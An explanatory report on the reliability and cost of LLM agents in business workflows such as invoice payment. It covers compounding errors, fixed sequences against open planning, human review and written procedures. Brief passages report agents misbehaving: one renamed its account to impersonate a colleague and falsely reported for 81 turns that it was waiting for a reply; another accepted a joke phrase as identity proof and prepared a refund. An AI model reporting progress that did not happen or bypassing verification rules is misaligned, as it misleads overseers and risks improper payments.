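# The cost of making LLM agents reliable in long-running business workflows

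## Long-running business agents and what their reliability costs

An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until its task is complete. Companies use agents for workflows, which are repeatable business processes with several dependent steps, such as paying a supplier's invoice or closing the month's books. A case is one instance of a workflow, such as a single invoice. Completing one case in a demonstration is little evidence that an agent is reliable, because the company has thousands of cases and needs the agent to complete each one correctly or hand it to a person before it goes wrong.

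Reliability is the probability that a case ends correctly under stated conditions. A reliability figure means little unless the reader knows whether it covers the agent alone or the whole process. For example, an agent may get 90% of invoices right on its own, while the process gets 99% right because people check some of the work. Raising either figure costs money, and the price of the model is only part of that cost.

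### One invoice

In an invented example, a supplier bills a manufacturer for 400 steel brackets at $5.20 each, or $2,080 in all. A language model by itself can only take in and produce text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools, stores the state of the work and applies checks. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering article by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the harness as the loop that calls the model and routes its requests to the relevant infrastructure.

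The harness first assembles a context, which is everything the model is given to read at that step. Here it contains the company's instructions, the text of the invoice and a description of the available tools. The model picks out the supplier, quantity, price and order number. It then outputs a tool call, a request for the harness to carry out an operation, in this case fetching the purchase order. The harness runs the query in the company's finance system, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

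The next steps have the same form. The purchase order is for 400 brackets, and the warehouse's receipt confirms that 400 arrived. Accountants call this comparison of order, receipt and invoice a three-way match, and it is among the routine queries in *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in enterprise finance. The quantities agree, but the invoice charges $5.20 per bracket and the contract gives $5.00. A rule that rejected every difference would stop here, but it would also reject many legitimate invoices, so matching in practice is looser. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes an invoice-matching agent that considers tolerances, limits, earlier invoices and customer-specific rules. The manufacturer's agent searches the contract folder and finds an amendment that allows a 4% increase on orders placed after 1 March. It checks the order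 date, accepts the price and makes its last tool call, which posts a payment of $2,080.

An agent that looks up the wrong order can look again, but that last call sends a payment out of the company. Realistic tests now include live records of this kind. *Anchor* (2026) introduced ERP-Bench, a set of 300 tasks in which agents act on the same persistent purchase orders and invoices as office staff, through a programming interface or the standard web client. Success therefore depends on the state of those records, not on the agent's closing message. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent reports a flight as booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. One attempt at a case is a run, and the full record of its steps is the trajectory. The correct payment may be missing after a tidy trajectory or present after one full of mistakes.

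Researchers use the word "agent" differently. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define it as the model plus its harness. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, use it only for the model and its prompting. They also conclude that nobody has yet established how much of the ability to finish long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness. A reliability figure therefore applies to a specific model and harness together, and a company that replaces either one needs to measure reliability again.

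### What makes the task long

Wang and colleagues call a task long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on keeping state, maintaining dependencies between steps, or recovering across repeated interactions. The invoice task meets all three criteria, although it takes only twenty steps. The agent has to keep the order number from an early step until the end. Its decision about the price depends on an earlier search having found the right contract. If the connection drops just after the payment call, something has to check whether the payment went through before the agent tries again. Sorting 500 unrelated e-mails takes far more steps but isn't long-horizon by this definition, because a mistake with one e-mail doesn't affect the others.

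Step counts also mislead because part of a run's length may come from errors. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task that requires twenty operations into a run of eighty.

A long task also differs from a long context. Chen and colleagues distinguish between a task's horizon (how many dependent decisions it requires), context length (how much text a model can read at once), and memory (whether information persists from one step or session to the next). A large context does not by itself make an agent work steadily. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business with runs of more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words), every model had some runs that derailed and rarely recovered, with no clear relation to the context filling up. A harness can also support a long task with a short context. Anthropic keeps a log of every event outside the model's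 context, so that after a crash a new harness can read the log and resume from the last entry. It is harder to decide which parts of the log the model needs to see next.

### How small errors add up

If a case succeeds only when all *n* of its steps are right, and each step is right with probability *p* independently of the others, the case succeeds with probability *pⁿ*.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
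|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 96% | 90% |

An agent with a 0.5% error rate at each step fails on about one in ten invoices that take 20 steps. To complete 90% of 100-step workflows correctly, it would have to reduce that error rate to about 0.1%.

The formula can also be solved for the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to a chosen level *s*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives this number as ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), where *p* is the success rate per step. At 99.5% per step, an agent has a 50% chance of completing 138 steps and a 90% chance of completing 21, but it can take only two steps before its chance of success falls to 99%.

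Sinha and colleagues point out that when steps are already accurate, halving the remaining error roughly doubles the length of task an agent can complete, so progress that looks slight on short tests may be large in use. Their experiments support this. On a task of looking up numbers and adding them, with at least 80% accuracy required, the largest models that answered directly failed beyond about six additions in one go, while GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, managed 2,176. But finance departments usually require very high reliability, which sharply shortens the tasks an agent can be trusted with. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) calculated that if the failure rate is constant, each further "nine" of required reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the achievable length of a task by ten.

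### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The calculation assumes that every step has the same independent risk of error and that no error can be repaired. Neither assumption holds for real agents, so the result can be too high or too low.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of repair with a small model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond rescue. The model's parameters are illustrative, not measured. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. With no repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If each contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of getting rid of its error, survival rises to about 60%. The whole improvement comes from recovery, since the agent makes new errors at the same rate in both versions.

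Errors also cluster in hard cases. An average success rate of 90% could mean that every invoice has a 90% chance, or that nine invoices in ten always succeed and the tenth, which has a handwritten credit note, always fails. Three attempts at the same invoice would all succeed 73% of the time if every invoice had the same chance, but 90% of the time if the failures were all on the hard invoices (evaluators call this measure pass^k, here with *k* = 3). Data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on tasks of known length, show substantial clustering. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Rerunning a failed invoice will therefore help less than it would if errors were independent. But a company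 that could recognise its hard invoices in advance could leave many of the others unchecked.

Clustering also makes published results hard to extrapolate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the tasks agents completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time, whereas a constant failure rate implies a factor of about three. METR could not measure the task length for 95% success with confidence. In February 2026, Ord withdrew his constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk of failure falls as a run proceeds. But Zhao has since shown that a curve of success against task length cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant or even a rising risk, can produce the same curve.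 Ord's warning about high reliability still holds, because two curves that fit METR's data about equally well differ by a factor of twenty on how long a task an agent can do at 99% reliability. A company therefore cannot rely on either curve to estimate that length for its own agents.

Finally, one early error can spoil many later steps. Wang and colleagues describe an agent working in a simulated software company. It was told to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of the run's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, and those two caused the failure. Multiplying the success probabilities of 98 independent steps is therefore a poor way to model a run like this.

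Experiments suggest that a model's earlier errors can cause later ones. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in a model's earlier output, its later answers got worse, and larger models were no less affected. The models they tested that reason before answering did not show the effect, so it may matter less now than it did. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested older and mostly small models, whose accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, always succeeded at following a hidden chain of records for four steps, but succeeded 87% of the time at eight steps and 13% at sixteen. If its error rate per step had stayed the same as in the eight-step runs, it would have succeeded about 75% of the time at sixteen.

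The decline is sometimes less steep. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that ten models averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, where compounding predicts a long-task average of about 34%. One of the models, Qwen3 30B, did worse on long tasks than compounding predicts (22.2% against 33%). Chen and colleagues seem right to call independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

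Errors in one case may also carry over into later ones. In a 2025 test by the research group Penrose Labs, described in the Australian financial-advice publication ifa, models closed a real company's books month after month. The strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of an accountant's after the first month, but were later more than 15% out because mistakes carried over from each month to the next. The models are now old, but each month's books still start from the previous month's balances.

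### Four kinds of cost

The first cost is building and maintaining the system. Someone has to write the harness, connect it to the finance system, supply the company's rules, write tests, and keep all of this up to date after launch. For example, Anthropic added context resets to its harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when it neared its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this tendency, so the resets were no longer needed.

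The same model can apparently produce a good invoice agent or a poor one, depending on how the agent is built. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) had models build agents for business workflows, including one very close to the invoice example, which reviews supplier invoices against contracts and company policy and flags anomalies. Each model built the agent three times, and the score averages the worst of the three results over 60 test items. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% in the researchers' own harness, but 26% when the harness also had it write an internal test and improve the agent against it. GPT-5.5 scored at most 11% in the researchers' harness and 81% in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Two weaker models struggled to deliver a usable agent at all and scored zero.

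The second cost is running the model, which grows with the number of steps, including those that only repeat or undo earlier ones, and with the amount of context at each step. The third is human review. The fourth is silent errors, which are not flagged when they happen and surface later as an overpayment, a duplicate payment or a dispute with a supplier.

For the invented manufacturer, the illustrative figures are these:

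| Item | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|
| Volume | 10,000 invoices a month |
| Length | 20 steps per invoice |
| Model use | $0.50 per invoice |
| Human review | 6 minutes at $50 an hour, or $5 per invoice reviewed |
| Undetected error | $100 each |

Building and maintaining the agent has no natural cost per invoice, because much of the expense is the same whether it handles ten invoices or ten thousand. For the other costs, the ratios matter more than the exact dollar amounts. One review costs as much as ten runs of the agent, and one undetected error costs as much as twenty reviews.

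## Deciding how much the agent may do on its own

Each decision the invoice agent makes could cause a $100 error, and many of those decisions don't need a language model. A company therefore has to decide early how much of the work the model will control, and it has broadly three options.

In the most restrictive design, ordinary software runs the process and calls a model at a few points, for example to find the supplier's name on a scanned page. The model never chooses what happens next, so strictly speaking this isn't an agent. A looser design fixes the order of the steps in software but lets an agent decide how to do each one. The loosest gives the agent a goal and tools and lets it plan the steps itself. Many engineers, following Anthropic, use "workflow" for any design in which software fixes the order of the steps, and "agent" only for designs in which the model plans them. Since the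 business process is also a workflow, "fixed sequence" is a less confusing name for the first kind.

The usual advice is to start with a fixed sequence of steps and allow the agent more freedom only when the task needs it, as the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) explains that if the stages of a task are stable and known beforehand, fixing them makes results less variable, faults easier to trace and costs easier to control.

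The right design can differ from step to step, depending on how well the company can predict what the step will involve, how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how quickly somebody could check the result. If the company can write down exactly what should happen, ordinary code will do it the same way every time at almost no cost. Otherwise, the agent needs freedom to explore, which is safer when mistakes do little harm or a test exposes them within seconds. An action that could do serious harm and can't be reversed should run only if a fixed condition is met, however the agent reached that point.

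In *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, Phil Mui, who leads engineering for Salesforce's agent product, Agentforce, asks how much "subjectiveness" each step can tolerate. In his refund example, deciding whether the customer's identity is verified can tolerate none, but the model can have almost complete freedom in wording a polite request for the order number.

### The invoice, step by step

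For the invented manufacturer, the answers might be these:

| Step | Known in advance? | Cost of a mistake | How soon a check is possible | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | The fields are, the layouts aren't | Small before payment | At once: quantity times price should equal the total | A single model call |
| Fetch the order and receipt | Yes | Small, since the search can be repeated | At once | Software |
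| Compare quantities and prices | Yes | A wrong payment | At once | Software |
| Explain a price difference | No | A wrong payment | Minutes: a person can read the contract clause | An agent, free to search |
| Post the payment | Yes | Money leaves the company | Perhaps weeks, when a supplier complains | Software, under fixed conditions |

Only the search for an explanation needs an agent. The formula for compounding errors gives a rough estimate of the benefit of giving the other steps to software. If the model is 99.5% accurate per step and software takes over fifteen of the twenty steps without making errors, the share of correct invoices rises from about 90% to about 97.5%, and wrong invoices fall from roughly 950 a month to 250. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the steps left to the model are the hard ones, where its error rate will be above its average.

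A company can use its existing records to find out how predictable its process is. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) does this with a public log of 251,734 purchasing and payment cases at a multinational company. The median case had five recorded events, but about one in a hundred had more than 24, and the longest had 990. The paper also measures how much the next action varied in each situation. After a change of approval, predicting the next action was about as hard as guessing among nine equally likely options (an entropy of 3.19 bits). It was almost as hard after price changes on some of the most valuable orders (2.88 bits).

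Pal and Bhattacharya then worked out which steps could run without a person. A step qualified if the log held at least 50 examples of the same situation, the value at stake was below a limit, and the next action was predictable enough. When they allowed up to two bits of uncertainty about the next action (equivalent to four equally likely options), 72% of steps qualified, but only 50% of cases qualified at every step. At a limit of 1.5 bits, the shares fell to 53% and 7%. Much of the drop came from 33 common situations, such as the arrival of an invoice. These made up 13% of decisions in the later part of the log but occurred in 69% of cases.

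They also simulated an agent that always took the most common next action. Allowed two bits of uncertainty, it completed 16% of the later cases without help and without departing from what the staff had done. A language model that could read the documents would probably do better, and a departure from the record isn't always a mistake. But any agent can automate most steps and still complete few cases alone. If most invoices take twenty steps and one of those steps needs a person, automating the other nineteen still leaves a person working on most invoices.

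### Fixed sequences against open planning

The broadest direct comparison is in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026), where Kumar, Lei and colleagues built agents for 19 tasks in areas such as finance, health and planning. For each task, they wrote a fixed sequence of steps by hand, then gave the same tools to an agent that chose its own next step. The fixed sequences scored an average of 0.64 (mostly a measure of accuracy) and cost $0.70 per 100 cases, while the free agent scored 0.56 and cost $1.66. The difference in scores was largest on tasks with definite rules or calculations. On questions about financial data, the fixed sequence scored 0.75 and the agent 0.32. On tax rules, they scored 0.50 and 0.15.

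The free agent still did better on seven of the 19 tasks, including a test of retail customer service. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the free agent, because it worked from a default prompt while the researchers spent about six weeks building and tuning their systems. All the agents used DeepSeek-V3.1, which is now an old model.

Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, got the opposite result. They tested two ways of taking a customer through a flowchart, both with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, software kept track of the current place in the flowchart, showed the model only the instructions for that place, and made an extra model call at each junction to choose a branch. In the other, the model had the whole flowchart in its context and found its own way. Each version handled 200 simulated conversations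 per subject:

| Subject | Failures when software tracked the place | Failures with the whole procedure in context |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 24% | 11.5% |
| Technical support | 9% | 0.5% |
| Insurance claims | 17% | 5% |

A Claude model graded the conversations and might have favoured the freer style, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also gave the freer version higher marks for task success, accuracy and consistency. Keeping the whole procedure in context cost five cents more per insurance conversation (22 cents against 17). If a person had to review every failure, at the illustrative $5 per review, twelve fewer failures in a hundred would save 60 cents per conversation, far more than the extra five cents.

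These results conflict less than they seem to. In Dennis and colleagues' fixed version, a model still chose the branches, and it saw only one piece of the procedure when it wrote its replies. Kumar and colleagues wrote their sequences as programs, which could settle many of these choices in code. Dennis and colleagues' conversations also involved no databases or payments, and they accept that fixed sequences may still help where those are involved. For the invoice agent, this suggests fixing a branch in software when a program can work out which way to go, as with matching quantities, and showing the model the whole procedure when the choice takes judgement.

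Exceptions are a more basic problem for fixed sequences. Nick Ung of the ride-hailing company Lyft warns in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) that overly scripted agents can't handle situations their developers didn't foresee. Lyft sends sensitive cases involving fraud or safety to people, but doesn't prescribe every step its agents take. Lorica concludes that companies should limit an agent's authority without unnecessarily restricting how it reasons. Suppose the manufacturer receives an invoice in a foreign currency with a credit note attached, and no branch of its sequence covers the combination. The company pays $5 for a review if the software stops, but may lose $100 if the software processes the invoice using the nearest branch.

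Covering more exceptions adds branches that someone must write, test and maintain. In *Agentforce's Agent Graph*, Mui describes how adding a product line can force a company to rewrite rules across many processes. A sequence built around an old model's weaknesses may also limit its successor, much as the context resets in Anthropic's harness became unnecessary with a newer model.

A strong model can reduce this upkeep by writing the sequence itself. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro draft and repeatedly revise fixed sequences for eight of their tasks, using tools that people had built. These sequences averaged 0.69, against 0.55 for the handwritten ones, and cost less to run. The 0.69 is inflated, because the researchers picked the best of five rounds using the same cases they scored it on. Some of the generated programs did not use the tools as intended and instead found answers by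 pattern matching and search, without calling a model. Most of these programs also worked on new cases, but a finance department would want someone to read such a program before it handled payments.

### What companies had in use in 2025

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of the practitioners surveyed, 86 had systems in production or pilot use. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had set the sequence of steps in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, but it works on its own within each step. Only one team let its agent explore without such limits, in an isolated environment with rigorous automatic checks.

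Of the 60 survey respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. The teams said they kept runs short because the problems were complex, the agents' planning was unpredictable and long runs were slow. Model prices were seldom a concern because they were negligible compared with the pay of the doctors, engineers and other experts the agents supported.

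Most teams also lacked a systematic way to measure whether more freedom would be safe. Fifteen of the 20 teams (75%) had no benchmark set (a fixed set of tasks with known answers) and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. Of 31 survey respondents, 74% had people check the agent's output, 52% used another model as a judge and 42% used rules. Respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% figure shows how common human checking was, not how much teams relied on it, although Pan and colleagues describe this group as depending primarily on human evaluation.

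The sample was small and not random. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and the researchers started with their own professional contacts. They recruited survey respondents through industry events, an online course and social networks. The main results cover only systems that had reached pilot or production. Without the failed projects for comparison, readers can't tell from this study whether fixed sequences succeed more often than freer agents.

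The findings are also old for this field, because the interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and models have improved greatly since then. Better planning should make longer runs practical, but it helps less when a company can't quickly tell a good result from a bad one. The insurance team, for instance, learned of some errors only from financial losses or delayed approvals.

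Lorica's review from November 2026 suggests that companies now automate longer stretches of work but still have people handle the final step. DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, but its staff remain responsible for the final analysis. Lorica cautions that most accounts like this come from vendors or from the companies themselves.

### How Salesforce came to combine the two

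Salesforce is one of those vendors, and its account of moving from open planning towards fixed steps also promotes the resulting product, but it is useful because it describes specific problems. According to Salesforce's guide for software architects, the model in the earlier version of Agentforce made every decision afresh from the user's latest message. Identical requests could take different routes, and an agent might return to a step the user had already finished. Even a simple exchange needed at least three model calls.

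During testing, an engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email", and a refund agent accepted the phrase as proof of identity and prepared to pay. Mui cites this as an example of a model interpreting language plausibly when the company needed it to enforce a rule. Rewriting the instructions did not solve the problem. *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work*, from Salesforce, acknowledges that the company's first agents didn't always behave as intended even with detailed prompts.

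Strict rules caused trouble too. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes a service agent that began recommending competitors' software to customers. Salesforce told it never to mention other companies' products, which made it useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. The team replaced the ban with a broader instruction to serve the customer's interest while acting as a Salesforce employee, and reports that this worked.

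The current design, on general release since February 2026, lets developers put fixed logic and instructions for the model in the same script. The architects' guide recommends using code for any decision that code can express. In its example of a bank transfer, software checks the details, the amount and the transfer limit, and the model can't call the transfer tool until the checks pass. If the amount is over the limit, the model explains the customer's options. Developers could restrict an invoice agent's payment tool in the same way.

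Some press reports took the change as a loss of faith in language models. Morgan, in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, quotes one Salesforce executive as saying the company had "more trust in the LLM a year ago". Another executive, Madhav Thattai, told Morgan that the aim was greater control, and that 90% consistency was not acceptable in financial services or healthcare. Mui's two articles explain the reasoning behind the design, but they don't show how much it helped because they don't compare error rates before and after the change.

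### Widening the agent's freedom

Salesforce compares today's agents to interns, whose manager gives them less detailed instructions as they prove reliable. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar progression at a Brazilian software company. Its agent, CodeGen, has an approval mode, in which it can read files freely but a developer must confirm every edit and command, and an autonomous mode with few interruptions. Developers typically started in approval mode and switched at their own pace as their confidence grew. For complex tasks, they could also ask for a plan and correct it before the agent changed anything. Updates to CodeGen itself went through development and staging environments before reaching all users.

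Pinto and colleagues report no error rates for either mode, so it is unclear whether the developers' growing confidence was justified. They also leave open whether a system could instead set the level of oversight from the difficulty of the task, the agent's record and the reversibility of the action. Experimenting is safer in coding, where tests catch many mistakes and developers can restore an earlier version. A finance department would take a greater risk if it gave an agent more autonomy just because its clerks felt comfortable.

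Many companies still want a person to approve consequential changes. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys in which the technology publication VentureBeat asked whether organisations let agents put code or system changes into live use based on automated checks alone. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, the share that allowed this for some changes, or were building towards it within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August (32% already allowed it and 24% were working towards it). Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

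The drop is weak evidence of a trend. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents, and each month's respondents were a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. More of the August group had the final say on AI purchases (53% against 44%), but the drop also appears among these decision-makers alone, from 88% to 61%. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools nearly doubled, from 31% to 59%. Such a large change in one month suggests that the groups differed in other ways too.

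Of respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% said that an agent or other language-model feature had passed internal testing and then caused a failure for customers within the past year. Such failures gave them reason to distrust their tests, but the survey does not establish why respondents became more cautious.

The manufacturer can gather better evidence from its own invoices. It could start by having the agent propose every payment and a clerk approve it. On the illustrative figures, this review costs $50,000 a month and produces 10,000 comparisons between the agent's proposals and the clerks' decisions, which are informative as long as the clerks really check. If the record is good enough, the company could first stop reviewing invoices that match the order and receipt exactly, and later those with a price difference that a contract amendment explains. Each tenth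 of the invoices that no longer needs review saves $5,000 a month, less the cost of any errors the clerks would have caught. People might keep handling requests to pay into a new bank account indefinitely.

The company should grant this freedom separately for each kind of invoice, because an agent that handles exact matches perfectly may still mishandle credit notes. It should also review the agent's work more closely again when it changes the model. Pan and colleagues found that some teams kept older models running alongside newer ones because an upgrade could break an agent that had been working.

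## Giving the agent the knowledge and context it needs

A clerk who has handled the manufacturer's invoices for ten years knows that one supplier bills freight separately, that prices in the purchasing system lag behind the signed contracts, and that a certain plant manager approves rush orders by phone. The agent has none of this information unless somebody puts it in the context or gives the agent a way to look it up. Somebody first has to find out what the clerk knows, which can be harder than supplying it to the agent.

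### Getting the rules out of people's heads

Most companies have written procedures, but they wrote them for people who could fill in the gaps. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), an Amazon test of whether agents can follow standard operating procedures, includes an example from a Texas clinic. The clinic's procedure tells staff to verify a patient's insurance, and then to verify it again two steps later, without explaining how to do it or why to do it twice. Experienced staff would know, but an agent usually guesses. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), when agents running machines met situations that their written procedure did not cover, they generally issued commands based on common sense, which were not always right.

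Experts often can't explain what they do, which can limit what an agent learns from interviews with them. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, studied this in maths tutoring, where earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and produced a three-step guide to answering a pupil's mistake. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and asked it to write a guide to how the experts think. GPT-4o's replies scored 0.25 points higher out of ten with this guide than with the one from interviews. When people who had never tutored maths used the guides, the new one narrowed their gap to the experts by half a point more than the interview guide did. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations did no better than the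 one from interviews.

The gains were small and came mostly from warmer replies. The differences in usefulness were not statistically significant, and GPT-4o did the scoring. An invoice clerk's knowledge is different, so the effect may not be the same size. The method is still attractive for the manufacturer because the company already has months of invoices that clerks approved, corrected or rejected. A model can find cases where a clerk departed from the written rule and propose an explanation for the clerk to confirm or reject. *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar exchange, in which an expert answers the model's questions about ambiguities and accepts or rejects each proposed rule. The expert's check matters because the records also reflect bad habits, such as approving every invoice from a familiar supplier without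 review.

Sometimes several people each know part of the answer. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) tested an agent that questioned one employee after another to reconstruct the description of a database table. The agent achieved a recall of 94.9%, often without reaching the employee who originally had the information. But the test used simulated companies, and real colleagues may contradict each other. If purchasing and accounts disagree about which system has the right price, more questions won't settle it, so a manager has to decide, and the decision then becomes a rule.

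### One rule, rewritten

Suppose the manufacturer's handbook contains this sentence: "Small price differences are acceptable if the contract allows them." The clerk knows what counts as small and where to look. After an afternoon with the clerk and the purchasing manager, the company replaces the sentence with four instructions:

1. Take the agreed unit price from the signed contract. If the purchasing system shows a different price, use the contract.
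2. If the invoice price is higher, look for a signed amendment that covers this supplier and item and was in force on the order date. Ignore the invoice date.
3. Accept the price if it is no higher than the contract price plus the increase in the amendment, to the nearest cent.
4. If there is no such amendment, or if two amendments conflict, do not pay. Send the case to purchasing with a link to the contract.

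The company can now write tests. For the bracket order, with its contract price of $5.00 and its 4% increase after 1 March, they might include:

| Invoice price | Order date | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| $5.20 | 10 March | Accept |
| $5.21 | 10 March | Send to purchasing |
| $5.20 | 27 February (invoice dated 15 March) | Send to purchasing |
| $5.20 | 1 March | Send to purchasing |

To write the last test, the purchasing manager had to decide whether "after 1 March" includes 1 March itself. The third instruction is now exact enough for ordinary software to carry out. Nandi and colleagues found a similar benefit from precision when they used a model to draft procedures. Without a list of permitted values, the model wrote that staff should calculate a smoking risk index "using preferred methodology". With the list, it named the three categories to use: never, former and current.

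Somebody has to keep the rule current, and the best person is probably whoever negotiates the amendments in purchasing, because an engineer would hear of a change only after the agent had got an invoice wrong. This person records where each rule came from and when it expires, reviews cases where clerks overruled the agent, and has the tests rerun after every change. If this takes eight hours a month at the illustrative $50 an hour, it costs $400, or four cents per invoice. It pays for itself if it prevents four undetected errors a month.

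### Looking things up

The manufacturer can't fit every contract into the context, so the agent has to search for some of them. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends giving an agent references, such as file names and stored queries, so that it can load documents when it needs them. Context engineering means deciding what enters the context at each step, what the harness shortens and what it leaves out. Searching takes longer than reading prepared material, and a poorly guided agent can fill its context with results from useless searches. Anthropic suggests that preparing some material in advance and letting the agent search for the rest may suit legal and financial work, where the material changes less often. The invoice process already works this way, because software fetches the order and the receipt and the agent finds the amendment.

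A search can return the wrong document without any sign of error. If the contract folder holds both an old amendment and its replacement, the agent may find the old one first and correctly apply its outdated terms. The harness can prevent this by hiding documents that were not in force on the order date, provided someone has recorded when each document was in force.

The agent may also stop looking too soon. In one task from *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026), an agent had to list all the products in a shop that met certain conditions. It fetched the first 100, found none that qualified and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. An invoice agent that read only the first page of search results could wrongly conclude that no amendment existed. A search tool that reports "100 of 240 results" at least makes the omission visible.

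Tool descriptions are also part of the context. Anthropic advises offering few tools with little overlap, because an agent can't be expected to choose the right tool when a human engineer couldn't. When Nandi and colleagues supplied many more tools than a task required, agents called a wrong one nearly every time. Current models should choose better than those of 2025, but removing a tool the agent never needs takes almost no effort.

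Clear error messages help an agent correct itself, though not always. *Less Context, Better Agents* (Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani et al., 2026) describes an agent that entered a hotel charge under the category "Hotel-Resort_Fee". The system rejected it and listed the valid categories, including "Hotel-ResortFee". The agent tried "Resort Fee", was rejected again and submitted the form with $25 missing. A tool that made the agent choose from the list would have avoided the problem.

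### Written procedures

Developers now often package procedures as "skills", which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, templates or worked examples. The harness makes a skill available when a task needs it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, most of which would take a specialist more than an hour. Skills chosen by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On the nine finance and economics tasks, the rate rose from 19.1% to 33.3%, so agents with skills still failed two-thirds of the time.

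Three of the combinations scored 8 to 12 points lower when they had to write their own skills before starting than when they had no skills at all. In some cases the agent confidently wrote wrong instructions, and in others it never found the skills it had written. Together with the tutoring study, this suggests that a model can help write down expertise if it has seen experts' decisions, but shouldn't be left to invent it.

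Longer instructions aren't necessarily better. Li and colleagues found that skills with at most three modules outperformed larger collections. *SoK* (2026), a review, notes that in an earlier version of the benchmark, skills made results worse on 16 of 84 tasks, in one case by 39 points. The largest drops came on tasks where the model already did well and the skill gave it conflicting guidance. A company should therefore compare results with and without each skill.

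The agent also has to open the right procedure. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, used tasks from the same benchmark to see what happens as this gets harder. Their results for Claude Opus 4.6 were:

| Skills available | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The right ones, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| The right ones, which the agent could load or ignore | 51.2% |
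| The right ones mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| A library of about 34,000, including the right ones | 40.1% |
| The same library without the right ones | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

When Claude chose which skills to load, it picked all the right ones in only 49% of runs. Two weaker models did slightly worse with the library that lacked the right skills than with no skills, apparently because they followed unhelpful instructions. Li and colleagues report, by contrast, that their agents usually opened the skills and that the remaining failures often came afterwards. The invoice agent can avoid this difficulty because the software already identifies each case as a credit note or a price difference and can load the matching procedure itself.

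### How the reading adds up

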